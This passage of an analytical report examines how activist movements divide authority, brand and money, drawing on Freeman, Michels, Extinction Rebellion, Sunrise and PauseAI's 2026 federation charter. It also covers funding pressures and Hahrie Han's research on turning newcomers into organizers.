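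### Leaders nobody chose, and leaders nobody can remove

Refusing to set up a centre doesn't guarantee that power will be shared. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) described the American women's liberation movement, where many groups had rejected leaders and formal structure in reaction to an over-structured society. Freeman argued that any group that meets for long enough will "inevitably structure itself in some fashion", whatever its members intend. Without a rule for who decides, decisions fall to people who are already friends and talk between meetings. Newcomers can't see how decisions were made or whom to approach. Members can't vote out leaders they never elected, and reporters who want a spokesperson pick their own. Freeman recommended giving named people specific tasks by a democratic procedure, holding them to account, rotating the jobs and sharing information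 widely.

Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), accepted that Freeman had written in good faith but called Freeman's article destructive. Levine defended small leaderless groups as a deliberate strategy. That defence is stronger for a dozen friends than for a network of chapters, where most members will never meet the people who speak for them.

Robert Michels had reached almost the opposite conclusion sixty years earlier. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, which had constitutions, congresses and elections and were as committed to democracy as any organizations of the time. Thousands of members can't all meet to run a party, so they elect officials. The officials learn skills the members lack, control the party's money and newspapers, and become hard to replace. In time they start to protect the organization and their own posts,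 even at the expense of its aims. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

Together, the two arguments suggest that a growing group will have powerful insiders with or without formal rules. Formal rules at least show members who those insiders are and set a date when they can be replaced. Fuller cites research by Marshall Ganz, a former United Farm Workers organizer, which suggests that accountability also improves decisions. Ganz found that leaders choose better strategies when they answer to members through regular, open meetings with real authority, and when the group depends on members for some of its resources.

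The internet has made the problem that Freeman described more common, since a movement can now form before anyone has agreed how to run it. *Twitter and Tear Gas* (Tufekci, 2017) studies protest movements that assembled through social media, including the Egyptian one of 2011, whose Cairo protests came together within days. *Book Review* (Schneier, 2017) relays Tufekci's comparison of such movements to inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. Sherpas carry the supplies and lay the ropes, so people with little training can get up the mountain, but it is no less dangerous for them, and they can't cope when something goes wrong. Similarly, online tools let organizers gather a crowd without the months of shared work in which they used to learn how to make decisions together.

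After a fast start, these movements often can't change course, which Tufekci calls a "tactical freeze". In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Tactical freeze*, she adds that having no defined leaders protects a movement from arrests and bribes at the top, but leaves it unable to negotiate with opponents or among its own members. An extract in Boing Boing's *How can networked protest movements hold power while staying flexible and inclusive?* (2017) describes how such movements still acquire de facto spokespeople, who have great influence but no formal legitimacy. Other participants attack them online in long fights that nobody has the means to settle.

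These findings come from case studies, so they show how a freeze happens but not how often. Irreplaceable's quickly assembled walkout of October 2026 fits the risky pattern of growth. A freeze could follow if some sites wanted to repeat the walkout, others wanted to lobby, and they had not agreed on a way to choose.

### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that helped lead the march on Downing Street in December 2026, let others use its name more freely than almost any other large group did. Under *Our XRUK Constitution*, any person or group can act in Extinction Rebellion UK's name without asking for permission, provided the action fits its principles and values.

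Early in 2019 the British organization's founders and members adopted what they call a self-organizing system, adapted from holacracy, a management method that gives authority to written roles instead of bosses. Each role and team has a mandate that states what it may do and what it is responsible for. Teams decide by consent, so a proposal goes ahead unless someone has a reasoned objection. They use consent because members found that full consensus "can easily get bogged down", as Extinction Rebellion UK's *Autonomy* puts it. Extinction Rebellion UK also argues that trust alone isn't enough. A small local group may not need the full system, but regional groups that work with national teams on protests, media and technology need standard ways of deciding, or they will keep "arguing from first principles".

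Extinction Rebellion UK has fewer binding rules than the word "constitution" suggests. According to its *XR UK Ways of Working and Constitution*, anyone who uses the name must accept the principles and values, but nations and regions within Britain may choose their own version of the decision-making rules. The *XR UK Constitution* acknowledges a point Freeman would recognize, that its processes won't remove existing inequalities among members by themselves and depend on people treating one another with respect.

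The weak point was deciding whether an action fitted the principles, because when nobody needs permission, that decision tends to come after the action. In October 2019, Extinction Rebellion protesters climbed onto the roof of an Underground train at Canning Town in east London during the morning rush hour, and angry commuters dragged them off. Many people in the group had opposed the plan. They could cite the rules against it but had no clear power to stop it, and everyone who used the group's name had to answer for it afterwards.

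At the start of 2023, in a statement headed "We Quit", the British group said it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its primary tactic, and it called supporters to a mass gathering at Parliament that April. This is a partial exception to Tufekci's pattern. A highly decentralized movement changed tactics together, probably because by then it had national teams and agreed procedures. But the change came more than three years after Canning Town, and people who preferred to keep blocking roads could do so with Just Stop Oil, a separate group.

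That alternative may have made the change easier. Fuller reports that a movement seems to do better when its organizations differ in strategy. In the civil rights movement, for example, the NAACP fought legal battles while younger groups held sit-ins. If variety across organizations is useful, a single federation doesn't have to include every strategy.

### Sunrise

Twelve young Americans founded the Sunrise Movement, which campaigned for the Green New Deal, a large programme of climate and jobs legislation. Two of them, William Lawrence and Dyanna Jaye, later wrote a frank account of how they ran it. Momentum, an institute that trains activists, had advised the founders that a small team could write a complete plan, the movement's "DNA", and spread it through training until local groups carried it out on their own, with no central organisation.

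Lawrence and Jaye recall in *Understanding Sunrise* that new volunteers were told local chapters, called hubs, were fully autonomous and any three people could act in Sunrise's name. This was true, but the trainers didn't mention that a steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, directed the national message, the election programmes, the fundraising and a network of nonprofits. The founders feared that activists who distrusted hierarchy would object to the committee, so they "just didn't talk about it much".

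The arrangement worked very well for about two years. In 2018 more than 70 young Sunrise fellows lived on small stipends in eight shared houses across five swing states, registering voters and challenging politicians. That November they organized the sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office that made the Green New Deal famous. Lawrence and Jaye doubt that the sit-in could have happened without the houses. But Sunrise was also hiring salaried staff, who often did much the same work as the fellows for far more money. By the third round, the fellows felt exploited, and Sunrise closed the programme.

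Salaried staff took over the work at Sunrise, which employed a dozen people in 2018, more than 50 in 2019 and more than 100 in 2020. The staff later formed a union. As volunteers learned how much the national body decided, they wanted a say in those decisions. The leaders set up committees to study the complaints but rejected any plan that would reduce their own authority, because they thought it would cause chaos just when Congress might pass a climate law.

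Another insider, Liao, who went from a local hub to national leadership teams, says in *Reflections* that internal politics depended on whom you knew. A participant wrote in the Princeton Progressive, a student publication, that staff removed most hub representatives from an internal forum and kept those they considered "involved in national". While staff dealt with their own conflicts, the wider movement heard almost nothing. In the spring of 2021, volunteers formed the Movement Democracy Project to press for openness and a vote.

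Sunrise therefore ran into both problems described above. It began with leaders its members could barely see, as Freeman would have predicted, and then built a professional staff whose interests diverged from the volunteers', much as Michels would have predicted. The hubs had ample local freedom, but it didn't satisfy them because the decisions they cared about most were national. A group can give its chapters a great deal of local freedom while refusing them a vote on national decisions. The old federations offered some of both, since their chapters elected delegates to the bodies whose decisions bound them.

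A budget shortfall forced part of the change that followed. Sunrise had hoped for around $20 million in 2022 but settled for $15 million. Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise General Movement Update* (2022) set out a plan to cut the staff from about 100 to about 65 by 2023, and 29 people took voluntary redundancy in March. A team that included a representative of the Movement Democracy Project drew up the new staff structure. The update admitted that hubs had lost contacts and support while the national body was focused on its internal affairs. Local groups were formally autonomous but had come to rely on national staff, so they suffered when the money ran short.

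Sunrise Movement also rewrote its founding plan. It described the drafting team as mostly working class and mostly people of colour, with members as young as sixteen. According to its *Sunrise 2.0 DNA Info Session*, all active members could vote in June to accept or reject the new plan. This gave members their first veto over the movement's basic plan, though a yes-or-no vote leaves most of the power with whoever writes the draft.

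Lawrence and Jaye would have gone further. They now favour an organization in which members hold final authority, choose leaders through regular elections or congresses, and openly debate strategy with them. They explain persuasively why volunteers left, but they reached their view in hindsight, after both had resigned from the leadership, and Sunrise never tried what they recommend. The pandemic also wrecked the group's plans in 2020, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Leading Change Network's *Lessons, explorations, and challenges in structure from the Sunrise Movement* (2022) describes similar tensions over volunteers' role in national decisions, but it isn't an independent account because the network's trainers were working for Sunrise on the redesign.

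The Sunrise leaders who kept control had some reason to. Lawrence and Jaye call the Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed in August 2022, Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, and the decline in its membership its biggest loss. An AI-risk group that expects the decisive vote within two years might accept that trade-off, but a group that wants governments to sign a treaty and keep to it for decades would lose people it needs later.

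### Where to place each decision

A sensible first test for who should make a decision is who would be harmed if it went wrong. A badly chosen meeting hall spoils one chapter's evening, so the chapter should choose the hall. A blockade that goes wrong or a false claim harms everyone who shares the group's name, so everyone needs some say in the limits on chapters, through delegates or a body that those delegates can replace. Writing those limits down matters more as the group grows. Kretschmer observes that a small circle whose members trust each other can work by consensus, but newcomers don't share the old ties, and the founders' way of settling disputes may stop working.

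Few studies compare groups that assigned the same decision to different levels of the organization. The ratings below describe how well the evidence supports assigning each decision to a particular level. That evidence is often weaker than the evidence that the decision is important.

| Decision | Level the evidence favours | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central demand | The centre drafts it, members or their delegates ratify it, and chapters may not change it | Gamson's groups with one demand did better, and Steedly and Foley found that specific, limited goals helped | Moderate for having one demand; weak on who should choose it |
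| Tactics | Chapters choose within written limits; the centre calls joint actions and can stop a breach | Local knowledge helps, but Canning Town showed how one action can harm everyone who shares a name | Moderate, from case studies only |
| Press | Chapters talk to local media; spokespeople with a fixed term speak for the whole group | Without named spokespeople, reporters and social media pick them, as Freeman and Tufekci describe | Weak: no direct comparison |
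| Alliances | Chapters make local ones around the shared demand; the centre makes national ones and answers to delegates for them | Groups with more allies succeeded more often, but a national ally's other causes affect every chapter | Weak on the level, moderate on the value of allies |
| Money | Both levels keep a share of members' dues, and the centre publishes its budget | Sunrise's reliance on grants left members with little hold over leaders and exposed hubs when income fell short | Weak: mostly one case, though Ganz's research on accountability agrees |
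| Discipline | The centre enforces a short list of written rules, with an appeal to people its leaders didn't appoint | Splits go with failure in most reanalyses of Gamson's data, and unwritten rules favour insiders | Weak: nothing here shows that expelling a chapter prevents a wider split |

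## How AI-risk groups divide authority, brand and money

PauseAI wrote down its answers to many of these questions in the first half of 2026. Until then, a leadership team of about twenty people had set its direction, though different members attended each meeting. The team made decisions on a sprawling server on the chat platform Discord, where anyone who missed a discussion could easily miss the outcome too. Volunteer teams did much of the central work, each with its own leader and chat channel, according to an earlier version of PauseAI Global's *PauseAI Organization*. An earlier version of PauseAI Global's *PauseAI National Groups* required national groups to follow the global strategy and adapt it to their own country, but didn't list the parts they couldn't change.

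New leaders took over in December 2025. They hired a small executive team, moved decisions into a shared database and adopted the rule that a decision doesn't count unless it is written down.

### What each level may do

PauseAI Global (2026) issued version 1.0 of its Federation Charter on 26 March. Under the charter, people who want to campaign locally as PauseAI can start with a local group, which needs little formal structure. They need approval from the national chapter's lead or Global's organizing director before using PauseAI's resources or appearing on its website. A chapter is a formally recognized unit that has shown it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold PauseAI's standards. It gets more support than a local group and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

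A March 2026 copy of PauseAI Global's *PauseAI National Groups* also sets out targets for national chapters. Each month, a chapter with fewer than twenty active members should bring in at least five sign-ups, and one with more than fifty should bring in twenty. Every chapter should also collect twenty signatures, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action each month, and stage a public protest every quarter. If a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, the organizing director gets in touch. The chapter may then get help to rebuild, or it may return to informal status.

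Each PauseAI chapter adopts five founding documents: the core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter may add to these documents but not contradict them. PauseAI's leaders say chapters decide almost everything else themselves.

Global keeps a few strong powers. Chapters use the name under a brand licence that Global can withdraw. Global also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it can take those back too, but it had not finished arranging this as of mid-2026. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and chapters pass important or national requests to Global's communications director. Every member signs the code of conduct.

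Chapters have little formal say over the people who hold these powers. According to a March 2026 copy of PauseAI Global's *PauseAI Organization*, the paid executive team sets strategy and allocates resources, and a board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes. Experienced volunteers can join an advisory council, but only by invitation. They may argue with the executive team until it decides, but must then respect the decision. Global pays the directors of chapters of high strategic importance. PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation, according to its *Legal Information*, and under Dutch law a foundation has no members who could vote its board out.

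Unlike Sunrise in its early years, PauseAI publishes who makes decisions. But volunteers who dislike a decision can only advise, complain or leave. PauseAI has rules for its chapters, as the older federations did, but so far it has not given them delegates.

It is too early to tell whether the system works. Twelve chapters took part in the federation's first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, and PauseAI reports that supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of emails to their representatives. This is decent evidence that chapters will act together when they agree, but PauseAI's leaders say the most visible results of early 2026 were mostly planned before the reform, so the reform's effect is "not yet traceable".

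### A chapter that wants a second demand

Suppose a national chapter works in a country where new data centres are pushing up electricity bills. A local group in one town paints a banner calling for a ban on new data centres, and the banner draws the group's biggest crowd yet. Other towns copy it. Within two months, the chapter's leaders want everything they publish to call for the ban as well as the pause.

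The group needed approval to use PauseAI's resources, but no central office could inspect every banner. The rule against contradicting founding documents doesn't help much either, because it doesn't stop a group from adding demands. A banner calling for a permanent end to AI development would have contradicted the charter, in which PauseAI Global states that it is not asking for one. A ban on data centres contradicts none of the founding documents, and its supporters could even argue that it serves the pause, since companies train their models there. But it would give politicians a second, easier demand to grant.

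Global's own campaigns make the boundary less clear. In 2026 the federation's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" used worries about employment to start conversations about extinction. The chapter could reasonably answer that it is doing the same with electricity bills. The difference is that the jobs campaign leads people to ask for the pause, while the banner gives them something else to ask for. But well-meaning people could disagree about which of these a particular leaflet does.

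PauseAI's code of conduct doesn't help here, because a polite volunteer can campaign for the wrong thing without breaking it. The code covers harassment, threats, illegal drugs and similar behaviour, with penalties from an informal warning to a permanent ban. The monthly targets may even make the problem worse. The banner is popular, so sign-ups and signatures rise, and the chapter looks more successful than ever by Global's measures.

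If the chapter is honest, Global would probably learn of the plan within weeks, because chapter leaders meet the organizing director every month and share notes of their strategy meetings, and their communications leads join a call every fortnight. Other chapters may also spot a problem that Global misses. A director of PauseAI Australia recalls proposing guidelines for ethical investment at a meeting of national representatives. Within minutes, someone from another chapter who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use such a scheme to look responsible without changing. This is one insider's anecdote, but it shows a federation correcting an idea before anyone published it.

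The press rule would catch some cases. A local radio station's request goes to the national chapter, whose leaders already support the ban. A national newspaper's request should go to Global, unless the reporter contacts a volunteer directly. The instructions could also cause confusion, because in March 2026 Global made each chapter's communications lead the main contact for the national press, but a few months later PauseAI's leaders said that important or national requests go up to Global.

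If the chapter refuses to back down, Global can withdraw its licence. But the chapter may have its own legal entity, website and accounts, so it could reopen under another name within days and take most of its members along, leaving Global with nobody in the country to use the original name. A large chapter with its own income therefore has less reason to fear losing the licence than a new group of six people. PauseAI is trying to create more of these large, self-funded chapters. Under the federated model described in *One year of PauseAI UK*, national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money.

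PauseAI could close most of this gap by requiring chapters to get its written agreement before they add a demand. It would need to answer within a few days, or chapters would stop asking. The rule would also have more legitimacy if chapters could appeal to other chapters than if three paid staff had the final say.

### PauseAI's warning signs

PauseAI's leaders have published a table of ways the movement could fail, with a warning sign for each and a planned response. Few campaign groups are so open about their weaknesses. However, several of the signs would appear late, leaving little time to act.

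| Failure | PauseAI's warning sign | Could anyone see it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| People think PauseAI wants the West to stop alone and let China win | Others quote PauseAI's own materials in support of the race | Often. The quotations are public, and PauseAI can correct them by pointing to its demand for a treaty |
| The public takes PauseAI for an enemy of technology | Journalists call it Luddite, or supporters describe themselves in anti-technology terms | Late in the press, because a label in print already has readers. Earlier among supporters, if someone asks them |
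| Outsiders capture the movement, or it drifts | Chapters or messages diverge from the core values, or an organized faction joins to take over | Late for popular additions such as the data-centre ban, which look like success |
| People associate PauseAI with violence | A faction near PauseAI advocates or uses violence | Sometimes, when the faction speaks openly. Not when one person plans alone |
| PauseAI takes money or attention that would do more good elsewhere | No direct sign; PauseAI watches its costs, asks trusted advisers and checks whether it draws on the same donors as other valuable work | No. Nobody can observe what the money would otherwise have done, as PauseAI admits |

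The invented chapter shows why PauseAI is too optimistic in calling drift "reversible by design" on the grounds that Global can withdraw the licence. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. That isn't drift yet, since the chapter steers its message back to extinction, but it shows where drift could start. If PauseAI asked every newcomer why they joined and compared the answers month by month, it would have a warning well before the banners changed.

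The table also lacks thresholds, such as how many hostile articles or stray leaflets should prompt a response, and it doesn't assign anyone to count them. During a surge like September's, when everybody is busy, people will probably miss a sign that nobody has been assigned to watch for.

There is also no row for false technical claims, a split or a serious mistake by the executive team. When a critic argued that skilled political operators might take over a movement like this one, a PauseAI staff member answered that the current structure offers some safeguards and that its decision-makers have shown commitment and integrity. The present leaders may well have both qualities, but the structure gives the most powerful tools to whoever runs the centre, so it does more to keep chapters from straying from the mission than to keep the centre from doing so.

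### Tighter and looser arrangements

ControlAI has no chapters, so none can propose a second demand. Its staff choose the message, and supporters help deliver it. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents one demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, with a button for visitors to take action. A staff-led group can also change course quickly, as ControlAI did when it turned from companies' scaling policies to superintelligence. But ControlAI's supporters get little practice in leading, and it has to keep paying people to do work that PauseAI's volunteers do for free. PauseAI's leaders say that ControlAI's operating budget is about ten times theirs.

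PauseAI US keeps local groups but is choosier about who leads them. It recruits volunteer leaders by application, asks for five to ten hours a week and looks for people who know about AI governance. In the volunteer listing *Local Group Leader*, which describes groups in twenty American cities, it also asks for strong experience of grassroots organizing. The leaders recruit volunteers, lobby elected officials, gather signatures and deal with local media. Someone who already understands the issue is less likely to misstate it, and an experienced organizer is less likely to lose control of a protest. But few people have both kinds of knowledge, so strictly requiring both would leave some cities without a group. The test also applies only to local leaders, and the federation's complaint when it withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US was about the national leadership.

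Humans in Control recruits for commitment more than expertise. It asks for volunteers who will give regular time and take charge of programmes, and it particularly wants students, parents and people in smaller cities or rural areas. Those recruits need more training than the ones PauseAI US looks for, but there are far more of them.

The most open arrangement is an event that anyone may host or join. Irreplaceable's October walkout could spread quickly because a student who wanted to hold one didn't have to found a chapter first. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations and individuals" worried about AI to its December march. Open events can draw a large crowd within weeks. But a host who never took on any duties loses nothing by ignoring the organizers afterwards. If a speaker at one site invents a statistic or insults a company's staff, the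 organizers can only disown the speech.

A group could use more than one of these models at once. PauseAI could let anyone host a one-day event from a fixed kit with the demand printed on it, but let only trained people speak in its name. The kit would have to say that hosting an event doesn't create a chapter. Otherwise, a surge of events would leave PauseAI with dozens of chapters that nobody had approved.

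### What the movement costs

PauseAI's leaders say the federation has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than fifteen countries. That averages less than $200,000 a year. In late 2024, PauseAI US budgeted just under $300,000 a year, including $260,000 for salaries. PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year.

The federation could run on so little because most of its people were unpaid volunteers. When PauseAI wrote an earlier roadmap, it had about €90,000 in the bank and described its spending as very low. It also listed a grant of $10,000 a month in Google advertising among its achievements, so one of the companies it protests against was helping it find recruits. Small payments can free up a lot of volunteer time. For 2026, PauseAI aimed to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year. It argued that this could enable someone who had only a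 few spare hours at weekends to lead a chapter.

Paid leadership is less flexible. In mid-2026, PauseAI's leaders described three possible budgets:

- With $300,000 a year, PauseAI would survive. It could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences.
- With about $1 million, it would add directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organizers, and real support for new chapters, especially in Asia.
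- With about $3.5 million, it would employ five regional organizers, senior lobbyists, a content team and a chief of staff, and it would run its first paid campaigns.

PauseAI would now have to spend more than one and a half times the federation's former annual average just to survive. The increase comes from replacing twenty part-time leaders with a few accountable ones. That may be worth the expense, but PauseAI can no longer shrink back to almost nothing when grants run out.

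The plan also funds growth before it funds some of the staff who would manage it. The policy director, whose job would include making PauseAI's demands rigorous, appears only in the $1 million budget. PauseAI's earlier roadmap also called for a policy director, at €600,000. The chief of staff, who would keep the organization from breaking as it grows, appears only at $3.5 million. A group worried about drift might hire these two before it buys advertising or adds a third regional organizer.

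In June 2026 PauseAI's leaders warned that their money would run out in October. PauseAI Global had paid all of PauseAI UK's costs until then, but could do so only until the end of June. When *One year of PauseAI UK* appeared, the chapter had no money from July onwards.

PauseAI was still active after that date, since the rally Mills reports took place on 21 November. Its public statements don't make clear how it paid for the autumn. A donor may have helped, the September recruits may have given enough, or staff may have worked unpaid. The rally doesn't show which, because volunteers can hold one even when the central office can't pay its staff. In late November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded Humans in Control and so has an interest in the question,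 but PauseAI's accounts also suggest underfunding.

PauseAI France is the closest the federation has to a solution. It has paying members and staff on its own payroll, and it started ten local groups in the first half of 2026. It must have income besides subscriptions, because a hundred members paying ten euros a month each would bring in €12,000 a year, well short of one ordinary salary.

Dues could raise much more with a larger membership. At ten dollars a month, 2,500 members would cover the federation's survival budget. PauseAI UK added several times that many names to its list in the September surge, but signing up is free, and only a small fraction of people who do so usually become regular donors. A group that wants dues has to ask while attention is high and give people a reason, perhaps a vote, to keep paying after it fades.

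### What donors can change

Two studies of the American civil rights movement disagree about how much donors change the groups they fund. Jenkins and Eckert (1986), in *Channeling Black Insurgency*, traced foundation grants to the movement over several decades. Most of the money arrived after black communities had built the movement. Donors favoured moderate organizations with professional staff, which helped to move the struggle from the streets into courts and offices. Jenkins and Eckert thought this may have weakened protest, but that it also helped to secure what protest had won.

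In the early twentieth century, the NAACP, the leading black civil rights organization, gave priority to stopping lynching and mob violence. It was short of money, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, was more interested in other causes. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that the fund's influence helped shift the NAACP's agenda towards education, and calls this process "movement capture". The education campaign eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so an organization can still achieve a great deal after a funder has helped to change its agenda.

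Donors can change a movement by choosing which groups to fund or by influencing what a group does, and the second is much harder to detect. Anyone can read a foundation's list of grants and see that it funded a lobbying group and not a protest group. But if a protest group softens its leaflets because it hopes for a grant next year, there may be no record of the donor's influence, since the donor may never have asked for anything.

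There is little public evidence about AI groups. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, has funded both PauseAI and PauseAI US. PauseAI announced its grant in 2025, together with four paid jobs, so the money plainly helped turn a volunteer network into an organization with staff. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to build public awareness around the message that nobody should build powerful AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. That would last about eight months at PauseAI US's 2024 rate of spending. PauseAI US was already campaigning on this message, so the grant isn't evidence that the donor changed anything.

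The Future of Life Institute says it takes no money from big technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It also says that its donors don't influence its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who has sat on its board since it began. These assurances don't cover how much influence the institute has over the groups it funds.

The most specific accusation concerns a different funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants for AI safety. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* alleges that the fund refused to fund any advocacy, or anything that resembled a call for violence, which it defined so broadly that jokes by fictional characters counted. The commenter says the fund told PauseAI Global that this was why it couldn't have a grant. The commenter suspects that the refusal made PauseAI's leaders afraid of upsetting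 big donors and their allies, and that they condemned attacks on people's character because of this fear.

Nobody in the thread produced a letter or an email from the fund. Even if the refusal happened as described, its effect on PauseAI is a guess about other people's motives. PauseAI's leaders said their reasons were nonviolence and keeping a broad movement together, and people can hold those views without a donor in mind. Minutes showing that the leaders discussed the fund before making the decision would be evidence of its influence. Another commenter suggested that a funder might make a deal in which PauseAI US's leader gave the name to the federation and set up a separate organization. This was only a suggestion, but it shows how a donor could settle a question that the members of both groups should decide.

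A lack of money also changes what groups do. Gates argues that underfunding can give an organization a "scarcity mindset", so that it misses chances to achieve something ambitious. PauseAI's leaders want a fundraising director so that the group is never again "one grant away from closing". A group in that position will find it hard to say no to its only large donor, whatever the donor intends.

Much more money may be coming, and much of it would come from AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of funding for AI safety depended on two AI companies going public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since done so. Chen also suspects that existing donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash in AI shares could therefore cut off many safety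 groups at once. One commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether that would matter, since a crash might also make the danger less urgent.

This problem is worse for groups that want to halt AI development, because a successful pause would probably reduce the wealth of donors who own shares in AI companies. Some of those donors may sincerely want a pause anyway. But a group that waits until it is offered a large cheque to decide whose money it will accept will decide badly. It could set the rule now, while the sums are small, publish every large grant with its conditions, and cap the share of its budget that any one donor may provide. At PauseAI's present size, a strict cap might mean turning down a grant it needs to stay open, so the cap could start high and come down as dues grow.

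## Turning newcomers into organizers

PauseAI would depend on volunteers for most of its work even on the largest of its three budgets. How far it can grow depends on how many newcomers learn to run a meeting, plan a protest and bring in other people. Its leaders said that the federation was getting about 200 applications a month before the September surge and already couldn't take in newcomers as fast as they arrived, though some chapters still had room.

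### Han's paired chapters

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied why some citizen groups are better than others at getting people involved and keeping them. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han spent two years comparing local chapters of two national associations in the United States, using pseudonyms because Han had promised them confidentiality. People for the Environment campaigned on environmental issues, and the National Association of Doctors got doctors and medical students to press for health reform.

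Han chose six chapters from each association and matched them in pairs. Both chapters in a pair worked on the same issue, in similar communities and with similar recruits, but one had a strong record of involving people and the other a weak one. Han told Good Authority, a political science website, that a group's success depends on many things it can't control. She compared matched chapters to find out whether anything the group itself did made a difference.

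Han described three models of activism. A lone wolf relies on expertise, studying the issue and writing legal briefs or comments on proposed rules. A mobilizer relies on large numbers of people, so makes each action as easy as possible. An organizer also wants large numbers, but identifies potential leaders and coaches them. Martin points out in *Building activism* that these are ideal types and that few real organizations use only one.

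The high-engagement chapters both mobilized and organized. They used public events partly to find potential leaders, then trained them to recruit and train others, which let the chapters hold larger events. One doctor, whom Han calls Dale, began by volunteering at a phone bank, an evening event where volunteers call other members. Leaders then asked Dale to run one and coached him until it worked. This small promotion was like the first step on the ladder of offices in the old federations.

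The high-engagement and low-engagement environmental chapters differed most in how much time volunteers spent together. All three high-engagement chapters held events that mixed politics with socializing, such as dinners, happy hours and bike rides. None of the low-engagement chapters did, and they tended to give people tasks to do alone, like researching a policy or writing for the newsletter. At one phone bank Han watched in a high-engagement chapter, volunteers spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks, and a man who finished his calls early stayed to keep his friends company.

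The high-engagement chapters also let volunteers help plan events. A member of a low-engagement chapter described a staff person who told activists exactly what to do "so that it's easy for them". Both kinds of chapter had standing committees, on which a volunteer could sit for months or years without a clear purpose. But two of the high-engagement chapters also formed campaign teams, each with a definite goal and an end date. People in those teams could more easily see how their work fitted into the whole, according to a review of the book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners.

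### What the pairs show about cause

The chapters in each pair belonged to the same national organization, so its name and mission can't explain why one did better. Matching also makes the town or the issue a less likely explanation. But Han studied only twelve chapters and chose them knowing which had succeeded. Matched chapters may still differ in something nobody measured, such as an unusually gifted leader who would have attracted many people under any model.

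Engagement may also affect how many social events a chapter holds. The low-engagement chapters held few partly because too few people would have come. A chapter with forty active members can hold a good dinner, which may help keep them, but the dinner doesn't explain how they became active.

*Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (Stepick, Rule and colleagues, 2015) collects responses to Han's book from academics and organizers. One respondent, the sociologist Edward Walker, wondered how freely groups choose between mobilizing and organizing, since their money, leadership traditions and available models limit the choice. Han partly agrees. The local chapters usually took up organizing only when something pushed them to, such as a staff shortage, and then tended to stick with it. The circumstances that led a chapter to organize could therefore also have made it more active.

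The two associations don't represent all causes either. Joy Cushman, an organizer who also contributed to the series, expected the members of both to be mostly white and middle or upper class, and Martin is unsure whether the findings apply beyond American groups of this kind. The comparison is still a good source of things for an AI-risk group to try, and it gives fair reason to expect some of them to work.

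### Three experiments

Han also ran field experiments, which give stronger evidence about cause and effect. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) argues that people are more likely to act when an organization treats them as if they had a relationship, by responding to their goals and remembering what they have done. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) reports that Han randomly assigned 3,750 members of a nonprofit advocacy organization to groups that received different emails and phone calls.

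Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* describes two experiments. In the first, people received an email asking them to sign a petition. Those whose email mentioned a personal goal they had given in an earlier survey were almost three times as likely to sign as those who got the standard message. In the second, an organization emailed new members asking them to recruit three other people. They were three times as likely to do it when the email mentioned that they were new.

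In the third experiment, callers rang people who had been to one event and invited them to another. In some calls, they first asked what the person thought of the event and what it had accomplished for them. Of the people who talked about the first event, 42 per cent came to the next one, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who got the ordinary invitation. At those rates, a chapter that rang a hundred people after a rally could expect about thirty more of them at its next meeting if it asked these questions first.

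People were assigned messages at random, so the messages very probably caused the differences. But Han measured single actions taken soon afterwards. Signing a petition or coming to a second meeting doesn't make someone an organizer, and the experiments can't show who was still active a year later. Adding a sentence to an email also differs greatly from the patient coaching Han saw in the chapters. The Commons Library reviewer, an organizer, was uneasy about this and conceded that a group could use such methods as tricks to get more action without building relationships. The effect would probably wear off if new members noticed that the warm phone call was scripted and that nobody remembered them afterwards.

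### How few people do the work

The best statistical evidence on local groups comes from the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) surveyed its local groups and more than a thousand of their elected leaders. The club had 750,000 members, 343 local groups and 62 state or regional chapters. It had to fill about 12,500 leadership posts, or one for every sixty members, and the average leader in the survey held more than two posts.

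The median Sierra Club group had 1,091 members, but only 27 of them (about one in 40) participated, even occasionally. Only four (about one in 270) were what the researchers call core activists, who gave five hours a week or more. An AI-risk group with 20,000 names and the same proportions would have about 500 participants and 73 core activists. Those numbers are probably too high for a list built in a surge, because Sierra Club members pay to join.

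Groups with more members had more participants, but the link disappeared once Andrews and colleagues accounted for the number of core activists. A large membership seems to help mainly by supplying a few people who do a lot. Participation was also higher in groups that raised money locally, ran outings such as hikes, and had leaders who worked closely as a team. Friendly local politics made no difference to participation, but it helped groups win recognition from officials and the press.

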